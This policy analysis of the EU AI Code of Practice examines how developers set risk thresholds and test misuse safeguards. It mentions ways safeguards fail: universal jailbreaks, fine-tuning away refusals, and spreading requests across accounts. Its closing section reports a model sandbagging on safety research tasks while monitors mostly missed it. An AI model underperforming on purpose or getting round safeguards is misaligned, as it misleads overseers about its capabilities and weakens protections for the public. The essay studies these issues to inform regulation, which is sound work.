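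However, Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and lists its own plans in a separate column. For the lower tier, it expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt. For the higher tier, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of use, and to suggest early-detection policies to governments, but it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation for this tier.

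Anthropic introduced this split in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about such constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but warned that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic's argument has less force under the Code, because Measure 4.2 makes release depend on the risks stemming from the signatory's own model. Anthropic therefore has to show in its Framework for the EU that those risks are acceptable, even if its voluntary policy no longer includes that commitment.

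The companies also differ in how clearly they say who decides. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks other developers already create, the board and the Trust must also approve it. OpenAI refers readers to its older Preparedness Framework for more on how it makes deployment decisions. xAI assigns "risk owners" to monitor and reduce particular risks but does not identify who can stop a release.

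### xAI's one-in-twenty limit

xAI used to have a much more concrete test. xAI (2025) had promised "quantitative thresholds" in its risk framework of August 2025, and the December version contained one for biological and chemical misuse. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the company had built an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

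This criterion is outcome-based. A model that answered 8% of the restricted questions would fail, and nobody would need to debate what "acceptable" means. But xAI left itself some discretion by writing elsewhere in the same document that the benefits of a release could conceivably outweigh the risks identified with a particular benchmark.

The number is less useful for judging actual danger. A model that answered four of 100 restricted questions would pass, whether those four were nearly harmless or covered the hardest steps in making a pathogen. A model that refused every question about biology would also pass, since the limit applied only to the restricted questions. xAI did not specify whether it would ask the questions plainly or disguise them as an attacker might.

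Repeated attempts are another problem. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. A user then has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may always answer one mild question and never answer a dangerous one. Still, an average over questions is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can obtain.

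How often a model complies with harmful requests also depends on how people use it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in its chat tests, and with 1% to 2% when users attempted jailbreaks. The rate was 30% on AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks that a model carries out as an agent. These tests are not the benchmark behind the 1-in-20 limit, but they show how much the rate can differ between chat and another setting. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, outside testers later broke the safeguards of a newer model, Grok 4.5, for under $300.

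The limit no longer appears in xAI's framework of 30 June 2026. The company also removed the names of the benchmarks it used and a detailed list of the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its models should not help with. It now says that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks", and it gives no reason for the change. Nothing in the Code required xAI to drop the limit, and the company may have kept it in an unpublished version. But xAI's published criteria became harder to check when it adopted the Code's language.

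### What a minimal text looks like

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any developer could adapt. It is based mainly on the Code and uses the voice of an imaginary company. The August 2025 version has one sample tier each for cyber and CBRN risk, with safeguards for both.

A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half of the time at attack challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt to train refusals and filter harmful answers.

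A model is in the CBRN tier if it can give expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR uses three models from 2025 as reference points: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each developer had decided, as a precaution, that its model might have reached the company's own equivalent of this tier, and had added safeguards. METR's imaginary company presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests is also in the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, shows otherwise.

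The safeguards for this tier are stricter. The company must verify that red-teamers cannot find a universal jailbreak, one that works across questions in general, in thousands of hours of testing. Like xAI's criterion, this one is numerical, but it measures how much effort an attacker would need. That comes closer to the real threat, though the result depends heavily on the testers' skill.

Yet the Code prescribes none of these details. METR says that the tiers and safeguards are its own examples and that the safeguards may not be sufficient. Its revised version of November 2025 includes a key that distinguishes passages derived from the Code from those METR added as examples or best practice. The basic structure comes from Measure 1.1 and the Act, including the tiers, the safeguards planned for each tier and the forecast of when models will reach higher tiers. METR treats its example methods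 for carrying out Measures 2 to 6 as additions.

METR also states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that it may not fully comply with the Code. METR has good reason to be cautious about a template it gives away, but a company could still fill in every heading that Measure 1.1 requires without reducing risk to the acceptable level that Commitment 4 demands. The template is more specific than the public texts of OpenAI and xAI because it matches safeguards to tiers and includes a test that a safeguard could fail.

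### A threshold that moved

Anthropic changed the criterion for its higher biological tier on 26 May 2026. *CB Threat Models* summarizes the earlier criterion, which the company used in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Under it, a model reached the tier if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use novel weapons. Now the model must be able to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its version history that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

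Two days later, Anthropic published its *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026), concluding that the new model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low. It described the new threshold as a clarification, reasoning that the arguments it had used to show that earlier models were below the old threshold would also show that they were below the new one. As ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* points out, Anthropic could therefore reuse those arguments without repeating the analyses.

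Critics disagreed with that description. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, said that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that the change weakens the RSP. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, also said the revision raises the threshold.

The critics are right about the wording. If a company raises a threshold, every model that was below the old one is also below the new one, so Anthropic's reason is what one would expect from a higher threshold. A better check is whether every model above the old threshold would also be above the new one. A model that saved an expert team years of work but could not replace a leading specialist would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

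It is less clear that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was close to it, although the timing is a reason for suspicion. The company had concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower tier, but it maintained that none of its models had crossed the higher one. The LessWrong post notes that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological evaluations, one on evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders and one on predicting the behaviour of RNA. Anthropic gave those results little weight, and two tests would not be enough to establish that the model could significantly help an expert team build a novel weapon.

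Anthropic changed the criteria in its voluntary policy just before a release in May 2026, contrary to CSET's argument that companies cannot do this. Anthropic published and logged the change. The change matters under the Code only if Anthropic also made it in the Framework it submits to the AI Office.

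## What "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" safeguards are

The companies' published criteria give little detail about how well a safeguard must work. The Code addresses this in one sentence of Measure 5.1, which says signatories must implement safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. Adversarial pressure means deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking.

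### The wording of Measure 5.1

The Code's Glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may do this through best practices, the state of the art (which goes beyond best practice), or still newer methods.

A filter that looks only for the word "bioweapon" isn't suitable, because users can avoid the word. "Necessary" can limit what a provider has to do. If blocking detailed protocols for dangerous pathogens is enough, blocking all of virology isn't necessary. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) used both "suitable" and "necessary" in its test of proportionality and added that the burden must not be excessive. The Glossary leaves out that condition. Recital (c) still calls for mitigation in proportion to the risk, but the definition gives little help to a provider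 that considers a necessary safeguard too burdensome.

In the phrase "appropriate, including sufficiently robust", robustness is a requirement, because the Glossary defines whatever follows "including" as "the minimum required by the term referred to". A safeguard that isn't sufficiently robust is therefore not appropriate, however carefully the provider chose it. Fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks follow "e.g.", so they are only examples, and a provider must also consider other ways of defeating its safeguards.

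The drafters added the robustness requirement late. The March 2025 draft by Oliver and colleagues called for proportionate, state-of-the-art safety mitigations, but its commitment on them did not mention attacks. That commitment required signatories to reduce risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final Commitment 5 requires only that risks be acceptable.

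### Eight examples, none compulsory

Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of safety mitigation. A provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, stage access to it, filter its training data, offer tools that help others reduce the risk, or use techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour. The list also includes techniques for making networks of AI agents safer, such as ways to identify each agent, and other emerging methods.

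The Code gives all eight safeguards as examples, so a provider could comply without using any of them if it had other safeguards that worked. A provider that used all eight could still fall short if the same attack defeated them all.

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks are not the only problems with these techniques. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, describes several others:

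- Data filtering is difficult because the same knowledge of pathogens helps both vaccine researchers and attackers. A model may also piece together dangerous capabilities from harmless material.
- Users can get past input and output filters by spreading a request across several accounts.
- Staged access makes misuse harder to monitor as more people get in.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends several layers of safeguards that fail independently. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. It makes sense to apply "sufficiently robust" to the safeguards as a set, since their combined effect determines the risk. Refusal training that often fails may be good enough if a strong classifier backs it up.

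### How robust is sufficient

Measure 5.1 does not specify an attacker, an amount of effort or a failure rate. The provider has to derive the standard from its decision on whether the risk is acceptable, because Commitment 5 makes acceptable risk the purpose of the safeguards. It can fill in the missing details using other parts of the Code. Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops scenarios of how each risk could materialise, and a misuse scenario has to include the person misusing the model. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match that person's ability to draw out what the model can do. Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough testing of safeguards the more the acceptance decision depends on them.

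The level of risk a provider accepts can determine how often its safeguards can fail. Suppose, for example, that 20 people a year would seriously try to use a model for a biological attack, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing mass casualties. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000. If the provider accepts a yearly risk of at most 2 in 10,000 and doubles its estimate as a safety margin, the estimate before doubling can be no higher than 1 in 10,000. Its safeguards must therefore stop at least nine in ten attempts.

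A weaker model might give each person only a 1 in 100,000 chance. The yearly risk without safeguards would then be 2 in 10,000, and stopping half the attempts would be enough. A classifier that stopped 80% of attempts would be sufficiently robust for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

This calculation overstates how much the safeguards reduce risk because it assumes that the people they stop are as dangerous as the people they miss. Those who get through are probably more skilled, so stopping 90% of attempts may remove much less than 90% of the risk. The Code doesn't require such a calculation. If a provider estimates risk only in words such as "moderate", as Measure 3.4 allows, then "sufficiently robust" is no more precise than those words.

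### Why model security has a defined attacker

The Code is much more specific about theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of the model itself, which Commitment 6 covers. Under Measure 6.1, the provider sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it will protect the model against. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Glossary describes the latter as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation, and who have major attack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the company.

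Appendix 4 then lists security objectives, each with default controls. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to stored parameters, the provider encrypts them with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys in a secure hardware module. The provider may replace a default control only with an alternative that achieves the same objective. All signatories therefore plan for at least the same class of thief, although each decides which would-be bioterrorists its safeguards should address.

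Even the security standard has no stated success rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the security levels developed by RAND, a US research organisation, for this omission. RAND describes its attackers in numbers, with one class comparable to a single capable person with several weeks and $10,000. But a system meets the corresponding level if it can "likely" thwart most such attackers, and RAND doesn't give a probability for "likely".

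The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) partly explained why it treated misuse safeguards differently from security. Some respondents had wanted more detail on which safety mitigations the Code would require. The draft offered only a list to consider, because the field had "few established solutions that are known to work" and a fixed set could become outdated or even counterproductive. For security, it could rely on RAND's Security Level 3 and established technical standards.

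This is a good reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the Code doesn't specify what kind of attacker they must withstand. An insurer can require a safe to withstand a burglar with power tools for 30 minutes without specifying how the safe is built.

A bigger difficulty is probably that misusers vary so much. A novice trying to grow a known pathogen and a criminal gang looking for flaws in a power grid's software have different skills and want different things from a model. Success is also harder to define for misuse than for theft, because a thief either gets the model's parameters or doesn't, while a jailbreak might produce one useful answer or hundreds. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still described measuring safeguards' resilience to new attacks as an active area of research. Even so, the drafters could have defined one minimum attacker for biological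 misuse and another for cyber-attacks.

### What a defined misuser could look like

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible definition. It works through how an imaginary developer might show that its safeguards keep risk low. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and a budget of less than $30,000. An attempt to cause large-scale harm counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

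The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests, then pays a red team to get the model to fulfil them. The red team is more competent on average than novice misusers. The developer records how many requests each tester gets fulfilled over time. If the service would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get around the ban. The resulting curve shows how much effort the safeguards require of a misuser. To estimate the extra harm from releasing the model, the developer combines this curve with expert estimates of how long novices would persist and how their chance of success grows with time. The estimated harm must stay below a set threshold.

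A Glossary entry based on this approach might describe a person without biological training who has EUR 30,000 and two months. Measure 5.1 could then require safeguards to limit the share of the test requests that person can get fulfilled. The Commission would still have to set that limit, and skilled groups would need a separate standard, but providers would at least be measuring the same thing.

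Another option is to define the attacks that safeguards must withstand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimal standard based on 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. No known or easily found combination of them should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks. The standard leaves out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the model's responses, so a determined expert could try much more than it covers. Even so, two of the four flagship models tested in July 2026 had numerous universal jailbreaks.

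Timm and colleagues consider their standard a minimum. Failing it shows that a developer hasn't used defences that others already have in their products, though a developer that passes may still not be secure. The AI Office could use such a test under Measure 5.1, but the test would be better at identifying weak safeguards than at proving strong ones adequate. It would matter only for models that need safeguards to keep their risk acceptable.

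### A jailbreak that takes experts many hours

Suppose a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards were removed. A team of experts attacks it for 500 hours and finds a universal jailbreak.

This alone doesn't show that the safeguards are inadequate. "Sufficiently" allows for some failures, and a novice would probably not find the same jailbreak alone. But the 500 hours are only the time it took to find the jailbreak first. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, a universal jailbreak is easy to apply, so if someone posts it online, the next user may need only minutes.

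The provider therefore has to consider how many people will get hold of a jailbreak and how long it will keep working. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. It updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist known jailbreaks. It also forecasts the risk a month ahead, because it assumes a serious repair could take that long, and acts before the forecast exceeds its threshold.

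The chatbot's safeguards are adequate if the provider expected experts to find jailbreaks like this and can show that the risk will stay acceptable until it fixes them, but not if its case for release depended on nobody finding one. The provider also needs a stricter standard when the likely attackers are experts. Five hundred hours is about three months' work for one person, and a criminal group planning a major cyber-attack could easily put in that much time.

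### A model with downloadable weights

If the provider publishes the same model's weights (its parameters), anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals and run the model without the provider's classifiers, account bans or daily updates. The provider can't recall the copies if the risk turns out to be unacceptable.

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take the release strategy into account. This should make the test harder for an open release to pass, because the purpose of Commitment 5 is to ensure that risks are acceptable, and publishing the weights gives attackers more power and the provider less. The provider might argue instead that the measure demands less of an open release, since fewer safeguards are possible once the weights are public. Oliver and colleagues gave this argument some support, noting that commitments might need to reflect the different tools available to providers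 who release weights freely.

If a model's risk would be unacceptable without its refusals, and people can train those refusals away, the refusals are not sufficiently robust and the provider must not publish the weights. It could instead offer the model through its own service, or train a model without the dangerous knowledge and show that attackers couldn't easily put that knowledge back. If the risk would be acceptable even without the refusals, the provider may publish the weights, but it would need a generous safety margin because it can't fix the published copies if someone later finds a way to make them more capable.

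Commitment 6, which covers security, exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with downloadable parameters. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, so a provider must have appropriate safeguards against misuse even if an equally capable model is already free to download. When the provider estimates the risk "stemming from the model", it could argue that its release adds no risk because the other model is already available. But it would need evidence that the other model is just as useful for biological attacks and that its refusals are just as easy to remove.

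Some providers' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a provider might advance its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. In July 2026, the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

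### A version for vetted biologists

A third provider keeps its weights private but offers biologists a version of its chatbot with looser filters, after checking who they are and where they work. The looser filters don't by themselves breach Measure 5.1, which lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Filters that block a vaccine laboratory's routine work may also be stricter than is "necessary", and recital (f) encourages providers to preserve beneficial biomedical capabilities.

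The provider must still include this version in its risk assessment. For this purpose, the Glossary's definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including versions of the most advanced model with few or no safeguards. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards and risks differ.

The vetting now has to prevent much of the misuse that the filters used to block, so it must also withstand adversarial pressure, including forged credentials and stolen accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reliably verifying users' credentials can be complex and may create barriers for legitimate users.

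There are far fewer vetted biologists than ordinary users, but one who wanted to do harm would start with skills that a novice lacks. The provider therefore has to consider whether the version could help an expert make a more dangerous weapon, as well as whether it could help a beginner make a known one. The security measures in Appendix 4.4 include background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased parameters. The Code specifies no equivalent check for customers who get less filtered answers about pathogens.

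A model version with looser filters for certain users has adequate safeguards if the provider confirms each user's identity and employer, continues to monitor use, and loosens the filters only as far as the users' work requires. If the provider removed every filter for anyone with a university email address, the safeguards would not be sufficiently robust, because one stolen password could defeat them.

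## What "state of the art" adds to the standard

Under Measure 5.1, how robust a safeguard must be depends on the risk it has to control. "State of the art" adds a different test, which compares a provider's methods with the best that anyone has developed. The Glossary in Samwald and colleagues defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

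Suppose the leading providers all check their chatbots' answers with the same kind of classifier and consider it the best method available. Using that kind of classifier is best practice, even if a university group has shown that another design stops twice as many jailbreaks. The university group's design may already be the state of the art, although no provider uses it.

German law has three levels where the Code has two. The Federal Constitutional Court set them out in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Under the "generally accepted rules of technology", an authority need only find out what most practitioners accept, so the law tends to lag behind technical progress. The "state of technology" (*Stand der Technik*, often translated as "state of the art") sets the standard at the front of technical development, even if most practitioners have not caught up. The strictest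 level, the "state of science and technology", applies to nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Act, as quoted in Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". If science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. The Code's best practice resembles the first German level, except that it depends on what only a handful of companies accept. Its state of the art is closest to the second, though the reference to "research" moves it towards the third.

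### Where the phrase applies

Lawmakers use open terms like "state of the art" because detailed rules on a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI Act is deliberately broad for this reason, and European standards bodies, which usually supply the detail, can take years to do so. Referring to the state of the art lets the requirement change without an amendment to the text.

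The Code attaches the phrase to some duties and leaves it out of others:

| Subject | Provision | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| The Framework | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | State of the art when written, and at least that after updates |
| Model evaluations | Measure 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling (how a harm could come about) | Measure 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Risk estimation | Measure 3.4 | At least state of the art |
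| Benchmarks for comparing a model with an older one | Appendix 2.2 | At least state of the art |
| Elicitation (drawing out all a model can do) | Appendix 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Tests of safeguards | Appendix 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Misuse safeguards | Measure 5.1 | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust |
| Security of the model | Measure 6.2 | Appropriate to meet the Security Goal |

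The phrase "state of the art" therefore binds a provider's methods of assessment more firmly than its safeguards. A provider that tests its classifier only with last year's jailbreaks, when much better attacks are known, breaches Appendix 3.3 even if the classifier is good. If the provider tests properly but keeps last year's classifier, the AI Office must show that the classifier is unsuitable or not robust enough for the risk. The existence of a better classifier isn't enough to prove either.

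The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not make this distinction and also required state-of-the-art safety and security mitigations. The Act's wording may partly explain the change, because Article 55 mentions the state of the art only in its duty to evaluate models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Code also requires the state of the art in risk modelling and estimation, where the Act doesn't.

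The European Commission describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks". This description fits the list of security controls in Appendix 4 better than Measure 5.1, which only gives examples of safeguards and doesn't specify which are state of the art.

Better testing can still force a provider to improve its safeguards. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of the attacks in an old test set but only 60% of those from a newer automated method. The provider has to use the newer method, so it has to raise its estimate of the risk, which may then be too high to accept. But the provider only has to improve the safeguard enough to meet its own acceptance criteria. If 60% already meets them, the test result gives the provider no reason to install anything better.

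The AI Office could also argue from the Framework, which must be state of the art and, under Measure 1.1, must outline the safeguards that each systemic risk tier would need. A Framework that planned only for obsolete safeguards would hardly be state of the art. This argument is plausible for extreme cases but weaker for ordinary ones, because the outline can be "high-level" and the drafters removed the state-of-the-art requirement from the commitment on safeguards.

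### How the phrase reaches safeguards

The state of the art matters to Measure 5.1 because the measure uses the word "appropriate". Best practice could satisfy the Glossary's definition of that word, but Recital (a) says that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

Recital (a) uses the word "often", not "always", and a recital normally guides how a duty is read without creating one. The recital matters most where a safeguard makes a risk acceptable without eliminating it. For example, an ordinary classifier might bring the risk just inside the provider's limit while a clearly better classifier is available at modest cost. Recital (a) gives the AI Office a reason to ask why the provider hasn't adopted the better one. The provider can reply that an appropriate measure is one that is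 "necessary", and that nothing more is necessary once the risk is acceptable.

The provider probably has the stronger argument if its risk estimate is reliable, since Commitment 5 requires only that risk be acceptable. But estimates of biological misuse are rarely reliable. If the true risk could easily be several times higher than the estimate, the provider can't be confident that the ordinary classifier is enough, and it becomes much harder to justify departing from the recital's preference for the state of the art. In such cases the Code comes close to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

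### When the best safeguard is too weak

A provider can also use the best safeguard in the world and still fall short. The invented chatbot discussed earlier has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 without safeguards. Its provider accepts at most 2 in 10,000 and doubles its estimate as a safety margin, so even the best safeguards would be inadequate if they stopped fewer than nine attempts in ten.

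Now suppose the best classifier anyone has built stops only eight in ten. The provider installs it, and the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000. With the safety margin it is 4 in 10,000, twice the limit. Measure 4.2 bars release, even if every competitor uses the same classifier.

A rule that required only the best available technique would have let this provider go ahead. Here the Code is closer to the German rule for nuclear plants, under which the limits of current technology are no excuse. But the Code's bar on release comes from the acceptance criteria, not from the definition of "state of the art".

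The provider could still offer the chatbot only to users whose identity it has checked. If these checks halved the number of people making serious attempts, and those who remained were no more skilled than those kept out, the estimate would fall to 1 in 10,000. Doubling that gives 2 in 10,000, which is just acceptable. The provider could also remove dangerous material from the training data, or wait for a better classifier.

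The provider could also raise its limit on acceptable risk, which would be much cheaper. If competitors are already selling equally capable models with the same classifier, the provider will be tempted to conclude that its own criteria are too strict. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify the new limit, and the release of similar models by others is little evidence that the risk is acceptable. Matching the leaders is therefore no defence under Measure 4.2, but their behaviour can still influence the criteria the provider applies.

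### When an older method is enough

Recital (a) also allows for the opposite case. Suppose a provider offers a very capable model only through a service that looks up tariff codes. Customers pick a product and a country from two menus, and the service returns one of 600 codes. Ordinary software discards any other output. This technique is decades old, but users can't type in a jailbreak or receive instructions for growing a virus, so adding even the best biological classifier would not make anyone safer.

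The example would no longer work if customers could describe their goods in their own words, because an attacker might then get the model to spell out a forbidden answer in tariff codes, a letter or two at a time. The attack would be slow and might well fail, but the provider could no longer say that it had *conclusively* ruled out the risk. For a chatbot that takes any question and answers in free text, an older safeguard will almost never meet that test, because nobody can show that no jailbreak remains to be found. A provider might meet it by showing that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, though the safeguard would then hardly matter.

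The exception also relaxes the requirements for assessment less than those for safeguards. The text of Measure 3.2 itself requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and a recital cannot cancel that requirement. Recital (c) allows the depth of scrutiny to vary with the risk, so the customs service might need fewer tests, but the provider would still have to choose them from the best available.

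### What the leading developers use

The safeguards listed in the companies' 2026 policies give some idea of best practice. Anthropic and xAI both use classifiers against biological misuse, so a provider that relied on refusal training alone for a model with dangerous biological capabilities would now be behind at least two competitors and would need a good explanation.

Practice on cyber-attacks is less settled. In December 2025, xAI relied mainly on refusals, but six months later, as models became more useful to attackers, refusals were only one of its safeguards.

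These lists show which kinds of safeguard are common, but they are a poor guide to the state of the art. Two companies can both report a "CBRN classifier" even if one classifier stops nearly every known attack and the other fails against publicly available techniques. FAR.AI's tests of flagship models suggest a wide gap between leading developers. To identify the state of the art, the AI Office would need to know how well each safeguard performs and how much it hinders legitimate users.

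Anthropic's policy also shows how a company's own standard can fall behind the Code's. Anthropic plans to use classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. That baseline stays the same as the state of the art advances, so Anthropic could keep to its policy without improving its classifiers, even after competitors had built more robust ones.

### Can the industry set its own level?

One objection to the Code's definition of best practice is that, if best practice is whatever providers accept, the regulated companies write their own standard. The drafters had only a few companies in mind, and a group that small could settle on safeguards that suit them by copying one another. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a method works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evidence on how effective AI risk management is in the real world "remains limited", so providers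 may sincerely agree on a safeguard that does little.

The objection is weaker against the state of the art, as long as someone other than the providers decides what that is. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine the state of the art or settle rival claims about it. They argue that the wider community of experts should establish it through scientific debate. The Code's vice-chair Ziosi co-wrote the memo, but it has no official standing.

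The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the think tank that co-wrote the memo, explains the reasoning. If the state of the art goes beyond best practice, acceptance by providers cannot be what validates it. Anyone can advance the forefront, as long as the evidence is sound, for example because other researchers have reproduced the result. The memo proposes three criteria:

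- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the measure now. A developer need not publish every detail if doing so would help attackers.
- **Proportionality.** The measure should offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where risks are high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability.** People outside the company must be able to check the claims made for it.

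By these criteria, the university's classifier from the earlier example could become the state of the art before any provider adopted it. It would have to work on a commercial service, not just in a laboratory, and other researchers would have to confirm the result. If it tripled the cost of running the chatbot, whether it qualified would depend on how dangerous the model was.

Availability is a sensible addition, because "forefront of research", read literally, would include ideas that nobody can use yet. Proportionality is more debatable. The Code's definition of "appropriate" leaves out the burden on the provider, and a proportionality criterion would bring that burden back into decisions about which safeguards count as state of the art. Verifiability would probably change current practice most, since companies publish so little about how their classifiers work.

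Recital (f) of the Code says that the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art. It also counts as an advance any alternative that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. A company with a better safeguard can therefore raise the standard for its competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to publish the evidence. But the recital does not require anyone to innovate, and because an equally safe but more efficient method counts, the state of the art can advance for years without any improvement in safety.

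Measure 10.1 has more practical force. If a signatory relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method to comply with the Code, it must keep track of why it chose that method and give this justification to the AI Office on request. Pointing out that every other provider uses a method would show that it is best practice, but not that it suits this model and this risk. But the signatory may wait for a request before compiling the information, which makes it easier to make its reasons look better afterwards, and the Measure doesn't expressly require it to explain why it rejected a better option.

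Both replies depend on officials knowing what the better alternatives are. The Future Society recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details, and that its Scientific Panel of independent experts give opinions on disputed claims. A register would let the Office compare a provider's choice with a list the provider did not write. But someone would have to keep it current. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs warned that nobody at the Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked the Commission to set up a technical foresight unit to do it.

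## Adversarial testing and what its results can show

A provider finds out how good its safeguards are mainly by attacking them. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act makes adversarial testing part of model evaluation and requires the provider to document it, but doesn't specify how hard the testers must try. Appendix 3 of the Code covers that in some detail. Neither text sets a result that a safeguard has to achieve, so a provider still has to work out whether the risk is acceptable if its testers failed to break a safeguard, or if they needed 40 hours to break it.

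### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a provider carries out, at a minimum, before placing a model on the market. The quicker checks that providers run during development, which Samwald and colleagues call "lighter-touch" evaluations, need not meet the same requirements.

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible for the test setting. The Glossary suggests showing this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and checks on whether human graders agree. External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. For safeguards, external validity is the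 hardest to achieve because people outside the test look for weaknesses that the testers missed.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including when it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the misusers in the provider's own risk scenarios and test the model with the tools and software people will probably use with it. For example, if a scenario involves a criminal gang that runs the model as an agent with the gang's own hacking tools, typing questions into a chat window isn't an adequate test.

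Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, is a practical concern. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If a provider uses one model to attack another's safeguards and the attacking model sandbags, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

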